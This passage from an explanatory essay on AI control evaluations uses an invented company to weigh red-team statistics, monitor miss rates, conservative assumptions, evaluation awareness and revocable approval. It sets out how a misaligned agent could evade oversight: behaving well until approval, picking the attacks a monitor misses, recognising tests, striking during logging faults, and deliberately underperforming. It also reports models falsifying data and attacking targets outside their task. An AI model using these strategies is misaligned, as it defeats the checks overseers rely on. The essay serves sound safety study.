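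Planted flaws can supply some of that evidence. In the earlier example with two red-team models, the first missed 6 of the 20 flaws, the second missed 8, and 3 of those flaws were missed by both. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 30% × 40% = 12% of the flaws, but both missed 15%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write and check software, uses a ratio of this kind to measure dependence. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and here it is 15/12, or 1.25. Three shared misses are too few to support a firm conclusion, so the company would need to plant more flaws before relying on the figure.

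*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats independence as a property of a pair, because the same checker may miss the same things as one partner but not another. People can also lose their independence, for instance by reading a machine's verdict before forming their own view. A second red team that starts from the first team's report may find more, since it can skip approaches that have already failed. But if the second team finds nothing, the company can't count that result as a separate trial.

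### How much evidence is enough

Whether a 9% chance of a serious gap is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. The company can make two mistakes. It can approve a system that has a serious gap, or delay a system that is fine. It should approve only if the expected cost of the first mistake is no greater than the expected cost of the second:

P(gap) × cost of a wrong approval ≤ P(no gap) × cost of an unnecessary delay.

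If a wrong approval costs *L* times as much as an unnecessary delay, the odds of a gap must therefore be no higher than 1/*L*. Kaur turns this into a requirement for the test. With starting odds of *O*₀, the likelihood ratio has to be no higher than

1/(*L* × *O*₀).

For starting odds of 1 to 1, these are the numbers of clean results the company would need. The campaigns have the rates from the worked example, and the figures for fixed cases are Kaur's:

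| Cost of a wrong approval, in delays | Independent campaigns | Fixed cases, 1% against 0.5% | Fixed cases, 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 458 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 4 | 915 | 92,097 |

The columns cover different questions because a campaign is a search for a serious gap, while the fixed cases are used to compare two failure rates. In both, making a wrong approval ten times as bad only doubles the number of clean results needed, as long as the trials stay independent. A company that starts with better evidence needs fewer clean results. If the initial chance of a gap were 20%, the second row would require three campaigns instead of four.

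Nobody at the company will know the cost ratio exactly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem: how many AI agents should have to approve a proposal before an organisation accepts it. It recommends choosing a plausible range for the product of the starting odds and the cost ratio, then checking whether the best rule changes within that range. If the invented company's managers agree only that a wrong approval would be between 10 and 100 times as costly as a delay, they can approve after four clean campaigns without agreeing on an exact ratio, but not after two.

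The company also shouldn't use a 95% upper bound as its best estimate in this kind of calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that doing so to be conservative can backfire. Suppose one monitor has caught all ten attacks in its tests, and another has missed 100 out of 1,000. The upper bounds on their miss rates are about 26% and 12%. If the company ranked its monitors by upper bounds, it would repair the first before the second, even though the first has missed nothing and mainly needs more testing.

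### A broken test and an unrepresentative one

A new clean result can also be a bad sign. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied how confident an assessor can be in safety-critical software that keeps passing its tests, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In one of their examples, the assessor has some doubt about whether the tests are independent. As clean results accumulate, justified confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed.

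A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the company starts with even odds of a serious gap and also thinks there is a 10% chance that its test is broken and will report nothing whatever the system is like. When the test works, campaigns are independent and have the same rates as before:

| Clean campaigns in a row | Chance of a serious gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 28% |
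| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 19% |

The chance never falls below 11%, so the company can't meet even the lower standard in the previous table, which requires about 9%. It eventually rises because a working red team should wrongly report a gap about once in every 20 campaigns, so 20 campaigns with no reports, true or false, make it more likely that the test is broken. The company can prevent this by planting a flaw in every campaign. If the red team reports only the planted flaw, the test can at least report something.

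Salako and Zhao found an exception for software simple enough that it might contain no faults, such as some nuclear protection systems. A long run without failures can't undermine confidence in such software in the same way, because a lack of faults would be a good explanation for the run. This exception is unlikely to help the company, since a monitor that relies on an AI model's judgement will almost certainly miss something.

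All of these calculations also assume that the test resembles deployment. Salako and Zhao's methods require each kind of case to be as frequent in the test as in real operation. Kaur points out that without some such link, a test that finds no failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. The failures might all come from cases that almost never appear in the test but appear constantly in real use. The rule of three would still give a bound, but only for the mix of attacks in the test.

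Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. By one measure of similarity, requests within the sets scored 0.18 with one another and only 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the sets don't represent ordinary use, but Kaur couldn't measure how far they are from real attacks because no large public collection of real attacks was available.

A misaligned agent makes the sampling assumption harder to defend, because it chooses which attacks to attempt. A miss rate of 1% over randomly chosen attacks is little protection if the agent can work out which attacks make up the 1%. An adaptive campaign imitates that choice better, but only if the agent would also miss the gaps that the red team misses. Singh analyses an adversary that waits until testing ends. The calculation fails entirely in that case, because every campaign would find nothing.

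## Do the test attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do?

Nobody knows how closely the test attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do. The invented company can measure how often its monitor misses its red team's attacks, but it needs to know the chance that the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing the deployed agent's first dangerous action, which is the figure Griffin and colleagues set as their target.

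Catching the first dangerous action matters because the company can then pause the agent before it does more. That action happens only once, so if 20% of such actions are missed, the company has a one-in-five chance of getting no warning when it most needs one.

### Three differences between the test and deployment

Griffin and colleagues argue that test attacks are only stand-ins for real dangerous behaviour because they come from a different procedure, take place in a different environment, and pursue a goal that the tester chose.

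The company produces test attacks on the login rule by telling a model to remove the rule, training a model to do so, or rewriting a transcript afterwards. Even if the red team uses the same model as the deployed agent, it gives the model harmful instructions that the deployed agent will never receive, then removes them before the monitor reads the transcript. The deployed agent, given only the engineer's request, might almost never produce a transcript like that. The company also can't easily collect examples of dangerous behaviour from the agent under its normal instructions, because it would presumably deploy only a model that had passed its alignment tests, which already try to elicit such behaviour.

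The test environment differs from the deployment because running attacks on live systems could cause the harm that the test is about. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They treated one collection of software environments, LinuxArena, as the deployment, and used 1,000 attacks in another collection, BashArena, to try to predict how well five monitors would do in LinuxArena. They defined safety as the number of attacks flagged divided by the number flagged plus the number that succeed unnoticed. If a monitor flags 60 attacks out of 100, while 10 succeed unnoticed and 30 fail unnoticed, safety is 60/70, or about 86%. With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless runs, the predictions from BashArena had a typical error (root mean square) of 10.1 percentage points.

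Olmo and colleagues then simulated the attacks instead of running them. They gave the attacking model the deployment's own tasks, and a second model made up the reply to each command, using the code and a record of an honest run of the same task. The typical error fell to 3.6 points. The invented company could do something similar with its own records, but LinuxArena is itself a test environment, and the method might do worse on a real company's systems.

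When Olmo and colleagues had the simulator criticise its own output, the simulated runs became harder to tell from real ones, but the predictions got worse. A test has to reproduce the features that determine whether an attack works and what evidence it leaves, and these may differ from the features that make a transcript look convincing.

The tester's choice of goal may matter more than the environment. In LinuxArena, safety varied between categories of harmful task with a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points, about twice the typical error of the BashArena predictions. A company that tests only a few goals could easily pick ones that its monitor handles unusually well or badly. A real agent's first dangerous action also may not resemble any goal the company tests. Companies will also tend to pick goals that software can check. A script can confirm that a login rule is gone, but it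 is much harder to write a script to confirm that an agent has slanted a research report's conclusions.

Fixing one of these differences does not fix the others. Olmo and colleagues' simulation made the test's tasks and systems more like those in deployment. But they used the same attack policy in both environments, so the simulation did not make the attacks more like those of an agent that nobody had told to attack.

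### Traces of the red team's instructions

The way an attack is produced can leave marks on it, which researchers call artefacts. A red team often tells its model that it has a "main task" and a "side task", and the model then uses those words in its reasoning or even in its code. After the company removes the instructions, the monitor sees an agent discussing a side task that nobody requested. Griffin and colleagues found that monitors often quote the phrase when explaining why they flagged something. A model may also repeat wording from its instructions' description of the harm, which a deployed agent would not have been given.

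These artefacts make attacks easier to catch, which lowers the miss rate. Suppose the company's monitor flags 95 of 100 attacks and quotes the phrase "side task" in its explanations for 40 of them. If it would have missed 10 of those 40 without the phrase, the miss rate would be 15% instead of 5%. The company can check this by removing the phrase from those transcripts and running the monitor again. Although particular words are fairly easy to remove, it is difficult to remove everything in a transcript that reflects the instructions.

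Other artefacts raise the miss rate by giving the monitor a misleading reason to excuse what the agent did. Griffin and colleagues had not expected some of these. Such a miss reveals a real weakness only if a deployed agent would ever produce the same feature by itself. If the company removes only the artefacts that help its monitor, the test will be harder but not necessarily more realistic.

In a real incident in 2026, monitoring failed in a way that, as far as Griffin and colleagues know, no published attack policy had produced and no monitor evaluation had caught. Test attacks with no known artefacts can therefore still lack something that matters in practice.

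### Giving the red team every advantage

Because the test attacks differ from real ones, the company needs a legitimacy argument, an explicit argument that its results on artificial attacks are evidence about behaviour in deployment. Griffin and colleagues point out that it needs one whatever the results are. If miss rates differ greatly between attack policies, as theirs did, anyone who calls the monitor good has to explain why the attacks that beat it can be disregarded. If all the miss rates are low, someone still has to explain why an untried policy wouldn't have evaded the monitor more often.

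Testers seldom spell these arguments out, but a common one is that the test was conservative. The company gives the red team every advantage, including some that a real agent probably wouldn't have. If the monitor still catches nearly every attack, it should also catch a real agent. The company then only has to show that its attacks are at least as hard to catch as real ones, not that they are realistic.

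Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, often assumes that an AI is always trying to get past its safeguards, knows exactly what they are, can plan without leaving any visible trace, and can coordinate with all its other copies. Its *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* makes a detailed case for this approach. Redwood considers each assumption plausible, and safeguards that work under all of them should also work if some are false.

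With these assumptions, testers can also avoid some very difficult measurements. To measure how well a model could secretly coordinate with its copies, a tester would probably have to train it to do so, and the training might teach it an ability it didn't have. Assuming that the ability exists is simpler. If developers could argue for safety by claiming that their model lacks these abilities, they would also have many more ways to mislead people, or themselves, by picking whichever weak experiment came out well.

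Redwood Research does not assume that the AI is good at everything, so the model has to carry out the red team's plan itself. The red team can take as long as it likes to prepare the plan, but it doesn't see the cases used in the final test. If it could choose the model's actions on those cases, nearly every safeguard would score zero, because there is nearly always some action that would get past it.

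Redwood Research acknowledges that the approach has drawbacks. A red team may give its model a trick that no real agent would have found. In one study, working out how often an AI should attack took heavy computation on specialised chips, which no AI could plausibly do through reasoning alone. Conservative tests also undervalue safeguards that depend on the AI having some weakness. Using one copy of a model to monitor another is cheap and may work very well if the copies don't collude, but it scores badly in a test that assumes they do. Redwood Research would use judgement to give such safeguards some extra credit, and thinks that about half of control research should make the conservative assumptions.

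### When a harsh test gives a bad result

Griffin and colleagues raise two objections to relying on conservativeness. One is that the more advantages the red team has, the easier it is to dismiss its success. Suppose the company's monitor misses 23% of attacks after an automatic search revises each transcript 150 times. A manager might reply that no deployed agent gets 150 chances to revise, and approve the system anyway. Since the company would also have approved the system after a good result, the test could not have changed its decision.

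The manager might be right. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* acknowledges that its automatic search uses feedback from the monitor in ways that a deployed agent couldn't. AISI says it is an open question how to find attacks that are both strong and realistic.

The best reply is to make the manager's claim testable. Before the test, the company writes down which miss rate would stop the deployment and which of the red team's advantages it considers unrealistic. If the result is bad, it reruns the test without one of those advantages. If the miss rate falls from 23% to 4% without the 150 revisions, the company knows that its case depends on agents being unable to revise their attacks, and it can look for evidence of whether they can. If the rate only falls to 20%, the revisions explain little of the bad result.

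This works less well for advantages that the red team can't give up. A search may need 150 revisions to find a weakness that a capable agent would notice at once, and rerunning the test with a weaker search wouldn't reveal this. A bad result also doesn't provide an estimate of the real risk, even if the test was conservative. A measured miss rate of 23% would then be compatible with any true rate from 0% to 23%. Conservative tests are therefore most informative when the monitor does well. After a bad result, the company knows which weaknesses to repair but not how likely a real agent is to use them.

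### When the monitor does well

The other objection is that even when the results are good, the company can't easily show that the test was harder than deployment, unless the red team's advantages were extreme. For example, the red team might have had the monitor's full instructions and hundreds of attempts but worked only on hour-long tasks, while the deployed agent works for a week at a time. Nobody can say how many extra attempts would make up for the shorter tasks.

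OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for very long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Those tests measured the model's behaviour rather than attacking a control measure, but the designer of a control evaluation could also fail to anticipate such misbehaviour. Even extreme assumptions about the attacker cover only the advantages that the tester has thought of. Griffin and colleagues note that even if no feasible attack policy could have given a different estimate, the true miss rate could still lie outside the measured range.

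The online discussion *On requiring very good capability evaluations* offers a partial answer. It argues that the red team only has to do as well as the agent could by working out an attack for itself, rather than find every possible attack, and AI models may not be very good at getting the most out of their own abilities. If ten strategies look equally good and the red team has confirmed that the measures hold against nine of them, an agent that doesn't know which nine were tested has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the untested one.

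This is a good reply about skill. A red team that has months to work, the monitor's instructions and a model as capable as the agent can probably match an agent that has to plan during its ordinary work. But an agent that had read the company's test report would go straight to the tenth strategy, and such knowledge is hard to rule out if, as Redwood Research assumes, the agent knows its safeguards.

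The reply also assumes that the agent is trying to get past the monitor. An agent that does damage because of a mistaken belief isn't choosing a strategy, so the red team gains no particular advantage from being better at strategy. The agent's transcript might confuse the monitor for a reason no attacker would have thought of. The conservativeness argument is therefore much stronger for agents that plot than for agents that are badly confused, and the company's target includes both.

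### What an agent could do and what it is likely to do

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence about AI agents into means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A control evaluation assumes the motive and measures means and opportunity, whereas Griffin and colleagues want to know what is likely to happen.

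Here is an invented example of how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the company's agent will at some point do something dangerous, and that there are only three things it might do first:

| First dangerous action | Monitor's miss rate | Chance that the agent does this first |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens a security setting | 2% | 70% |
| Tampers with research data | 10% | 25% |
| Copies data out of the company | 30% | 5% |

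An agent that tried its best to avoid the monitor would choose the last action, so the figure for what it could do is 30%. The likely miss rate is the average weighted by the right-hand column:

0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.4%.

The fixes for the two figures would also differ. The company has to improve its monitor on copied data to reduce the 30%, but it might start with research data to reduce the 5.4%, since research data contributes 2.5 of the 5.4 percentage points.

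Nobody knows the true values in the right-hand column. If the 70% and the 5% changed places, the likely miss rate would be 23.6%, with the same monitor and the same test results. The values also depend on the kind of agent. A capable agent that knows the monitor's weak points will choose the last action nearly every time, which raises the likely miss rate towards 30%. What an agent could do is therefore a reasonable guide to what it would do if it plans well, but may be far too pessimistic a guide if it makes mistakes.

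The company could try to fill in the right-hand column by watching how the agent behaves on tasks that resemble its real work. *Protocol evaluations*, an essay on testing safeguards, warns that a scheming AI could easily game such a test. A control evaluation is much harder to game, but it doesn't fill in the column. AISI also considers it an unsolved problem to use the weaknesses a red team finds to estimate how likely a given agent is to evade a safeguard.

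### Replaying real behaviour

The company can avoid most of the artefacts by back-testing its monitor, which means testing it on things agents have really done. After the failures with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access to it and built new safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. It then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity.

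When an incident is replayed in simulation, the model may not behave exactly as it did originally, because its behaviour is partly random and the recreated environment is imperfect, but it may come close. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test from July 2026 in which agents had acted against real people. In the simulation, the model frequently reasoned as it had in the original incident, and models from other developers gave similar results.

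A back-test can easily understate a monitor's miss rate. If the invented company built one from only the 16 harmful sessions that its monitor had flagged, leaving out the four that nobody noticed, the monitor would probably catch all 16 again and appear to have a miss rate of 0% instead of 20%. The company needs cases it found in other ways, such as from employees' reports or by reading a random sample of sessions in full.

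Griffin and colleagues add that past behaviour comes from an earlier model, so it only approximates what a new agent would do. The company could record the new agent's behaviour in a more secure setting, but that setting might differ from the intended deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a monitor that does well on past incidents may do worse on those involving newer agents.

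Real records can also help with the unknown column by showing how often a new model is likely to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared these rates with those after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

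The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

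The method works less well for the events that matter most to the invented company. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. If a new model can do things that the old one couldn't, the old conversations may not prompt it to do them. Somebody also has to recognise the misbehaviour in the replies, and for deception this often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing it.

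There may be no real cases of the most serious kinds of misalignment to replay in tests. IT Brief UK reported that in OpenAI's five months of internal monitoring, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, meant for behaviour like coherent scheming. Either such behaviour didn't occur or the monitor missed it, so OpenAI has no real example to test with.

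## What if the agent recognises the test or waits until it is over?

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars met pollution limits during the tests and exceeded them on the road. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured emissions on the road. Better laboratory equipment would not have exposed the software, because the laboratory readings were correct.

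Game theorists study contests of this kind as inspection games. An inspector with limited resources decides when to look, and somebody else decides when to break the rules. Suppose the invented company's agent gains 1 point from a harmful action that nobody notices and loses 9 points from one that the company catches. If the company inspects a random share *q* of sessions, and an inspection always reveals harm, the agent's average gain from a harmful action is

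(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*.

Causing harm is no longer worthwhile for the agent once the company inspects more than 10% of sessions. If the company instead inspects every session for a month and then stops, the agent's best plan is to behave for that month and cause harm afterwards.

### Behaving well until approval

Singh calculates how much harm an adversary can do with that plan. The result holds only if the adversary leaves everything the tester can see exactly as it would be without an adversary. The adversary must also learn of the approval before its next action and still be able to act afterwards. The company must be unable to withdraw the approval and must not inspect later sessions.

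The proof compares two copies of the company, one with the adversary and one without. Until approval, the tester sees the same things in both, so any test approves both at the same moment. It makes no difference whether the test is fixed, adaptive or partly random. A test that usually approves sound systems must approve the waiting adversary just as often. The expected number of extra harmful events after approval is then at least

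*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*).

Here *H* is the number of uninspected episodes that the approval allows. The chance of a harmful event in each episode is *v* when the adversary is active and *p* when there is no adversary. The last symbol, *γ*, is the largest chance the company will accept of refusing a sound system. With 1,000 episodes, *v* = 0.10, *p* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.05, the bound is

1,000 × 0.09 × 0.95 = 85.5, or about 86 extra harmful events.

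The formula doesn't include the number of test cases. In one of Singh's settings, ruling out an event rate just one percentage point above the reference rate would take nearly 23,000 test episodes instead of the 40 budgeted, and running them all wouldn't change the bound. The company could lower the bound by refusing more of the systems that are sound. Refusing half of them would reduce the 86 to 45, but few companies would want such a test.

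The timing of approval matters if the test and the later use share a fixed period. Suppose the period has 100 episodes. An adversary with *v* = 0.10 causes about eight harmful events if the company approves the system after 20 episodes, but about four if it approves after 60. Two tests can therefore lead to approval equally often but leave different amounts of risk. However, approval normally starts a new period of use, and in that case waiting longer doesn't help.

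A bound from a clean test can still be correct for the sessions tested, but it doesn't cover later ones, because the adversary has changed its behaviour.

### What happened after approval

In Singh's experiments, the adversary was a program or language model that was separate from the agent and could interfere with it from outside.

One experiment simulated robots working together. A harmful event was a command that brought them closer together than a set limit. Such events had occurred in 9 of 40 calibration episodes. The adversary did nothing until it saw the test's approval, which came after three episodes. Harmful events then occurred in 34 of the 36 episodes that counted. Approval came early because the test was lenient and only had to rule out an event rate of 88% or more. Singh does not propose that threshold as a safety standard. The simulation didn't measure whether the robots touched.

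A second experiment, on simulated banking tasks, had a better comparison. Singh took 48 test histories that had all ended in approval and continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once with the adversary active and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the adversary active and in none of 191 without it. The remaining task without the adversary timed out. If that task counts as a violation, the adversary caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with an interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

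A real adversary might not know when the company has approved the system. Singh therefore hid the approval from a language-model adversary and gave it an unreliable hint before each task about whether the test was still running. The adversary put the chance that approval had already happened at 7% on average during the test and 74% afterwards. With random hints, the figures were 14% and 49%.

The useful hints raised the number of violations after approval from 1.41 to 2.07 per run. However, some runs had undefined outcomes. When Singh filled these in as unfavourably as possible, the difference shrank to 0.28, which could have been due to chance. The evidence that the adversary could work out when the test had ended is clearer than the evidence that this led to more harm.

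Keeping quiet is easier for an outside adversary than for a misaligned agent. An outsider only has to do nothing, whereas the agent has to produce all the work a well-aligned agent would have produced. Singh's proof would apply to an agent that could do this, but the experiments don't show that any agent would try.

### An adversary that has orders to attack

An agent can defeat a test of its propensity to cause harm by behaving well until it is approved. This doesn't defeat a control evaluation, because the red team supplies the harmful attempts that the evaluation measures, so the deployed agent doesn't have to misbehave during the test.

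In Singh's formula, a control evaluation helps the company estimate *v*, the rate of harm when an adversary is active. Suppose the company introduces stricter permission rules, which work whether or not anybody is watching, and they reduce *v* from 0.10 to 0.02. The bound falls from about 86 extra events to

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 9.5.

The company still can't tell whether an adversary is waiting, but a waiting adversary could do much less damage.

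The estimate of *v* will be too low if the red team is less capable than the deployed agent or holds back. Holding back is hard to rule out, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without being detected.

An agent that can wait can also choose when to act. A red team might find that *v* is 0.02 while the monitor is working and reviewers are on duty. If *v* rises to 0.30 during a logging fault, the agent may do most of its harm then.

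### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In a control evaluation, the red-team model's awareness does no harm, provided the model tries its best. Awareness is a bigger problem for propensity tests, replays of past incidents and simulated deployments, because the company assumes that the agent behaves in them as it would at work.

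*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger added about 0.07.

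Some of the models were mainly recognising tests by their layout. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which tests and real requests could each have a benchmark or a casual layout. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 fell to about chance. The largest models in the study had only 32 billion parameters, so the results may understate what leading models can do.

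Leading models often mention tests in their written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given how often the model showed awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

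Counting these statements is an unreliable way to measure awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from AISI. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the previous version. But it mentioned a test without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that awareness was declining.

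Researchers can also look for test awareness in the numbers a model computes internally. Heidari and colleagues examined six open models and found a signal in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones. But the signal's strength on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

Methods that read a model's internal state to detect whether it has recognised a test are hard to check, because nobody knows when a model has done so. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it classified its situation as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of these methods. None could reliably predict the symbol, although the model was relying on fairly obvious cues. The methods were derived from the model before this training, so they might work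 better on an unaltered model.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test undermines the result only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters, and not only the prospect of being graded, makes these models more careful.

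Models also differed in ways that the averages don't show. Only 21 of the 140 changes that Nayan and colleagues tested in individual models were statistically significant. One model complied 30 percentage points more often when the introduction called the situation hypothetical. The measures of awareness were also mostly unrelated, with only one of the 15 correlations between them significant. A company therefore can't use a single awareness score to correct its test results.

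Experiments that alter a model's internals give more direct evidence. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one such experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving well because it recognised the test.

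Another possible explanation is that the same internal features also affect behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found neurons that were unusually active or inactive when the model mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at their normal level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. However, refusals also fell in runs where the model wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway. Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing statements explain only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing.

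In this model, then, saying that there is a test changes behaviour very little. Recognising a test without saying so could still have an effect, since the intervention also weakened an internal signal associated with tests. AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, report a more worrying result in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*. They found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

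The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), one model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe.

A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it would behave the same way in deployment. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They removed every detected mention of a test from the models' reasoning, but a difference in style of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in another. These models were deliberately trained to show the difference, so the figures don't show how common it is elsewhere.

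OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a 53% reduction. But Astra also mentioned tests more often, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. However, the check can't remove cases in which a model recognised the simulation and didn't mention it.

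Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. The company shouldn't dismiss harmful behaviour in a test just because the agent thought it was being tested.

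### Approval that the company can withdraw

Singh's bound assumes that approval is irrevocable and that no inspection follows it, but the company can change both conditions. Singh tested a monitor that checked for violations during deployment and permanently stopped the agent once it had enough evidence of an unusually high violation rate. The adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. In 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. It stopped the agent in 45 of those deployments and raised no alarms in 48 others where the adversary was inactive.

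The agent also carried out fewer tasks, 12.21 on average instead of 24. Stopping it early accounts for much of the improvement, since half as many tasks at the same rate of violations would have meant about six violations per deployment. The rate also fell, from 50% of the tasks carried out to about 31%.

Singh proves that with this kind of monitor, the maximum number of violations above the normal rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Suppose the normal rate is 1% and the company accepts a 5% chance of stopping a sound agent. Over 100,000 episodes, the guarantee limits the excess to about 1,400 violations, whatever the adversary does. The adversary in the earlier example would cause about 8,550 without inspection. But over 1,000 episodes, the limit is 133, which is higher than the 86 that the same adversary would cause without inspection. The guarantee is therefore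 most useful for long deployments, although the monitor may do better in practice.

It also assumes that the monitor detects every violation. The company's monitor misses some harmful sessions, so it needs a second source of evidence. Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of sessions in full and always recognise harm. If all the agent's harmful sessions get past the monitor, the reviewers will find the first one after 20 harmful sessions on average. After 45, they have a 90% chance of having found at least one. Because the sessions are chosen at random, the agent can't wait for the reading to stop.

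Approving the agent for a shorter time isn't enough by itself. If the company renews its approval every 100 sessions based on a separate test, the agent could behave well during all ten tests and still cause about 86 extra harmful events in the sessions between them. Each renewal should depend on what the agent did in those sessions.

Updates and further training can also change an agent that has no plan to wait. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to unrelated safety questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off. An operator that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore invalidate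 an earlier pass. When the company repeats its tests after a change, it should cover every setting in which the agent works.

New evidence can change a judgement even if the model stays the same. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. If the approval is revocable, the company can act on such evidence without first proving that its own agent has done something wrong.

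Some developers and regulators already expect oversight to continue after release. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, and its internal system can call in staff to stop a task. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. Neither example shows that an approval will be withdrawn in time, so the invented company should decide in advance what would end its approval of the agent. It could suspend the agent after one confirmed serious violation, after any change to the model or the monitor, or when the monitoring system fails a routine check.

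The company needs permission rules that stop the first attempt at any harm that suspending the agent can't undo, and it has to keep testing those rules while the agent is in use.

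## What may a developer claim from these tests, and who should check it?

The invented company now has permission rules for harm it couldn't undo, a monitor and reviewers for the rest, and a set of test results. Its managers still have to decide whether the coding agent may work on live servers for another three months, and no single test result is enough to decide that. To support such a decision, developers use the results to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

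### Claim, argument and evidence

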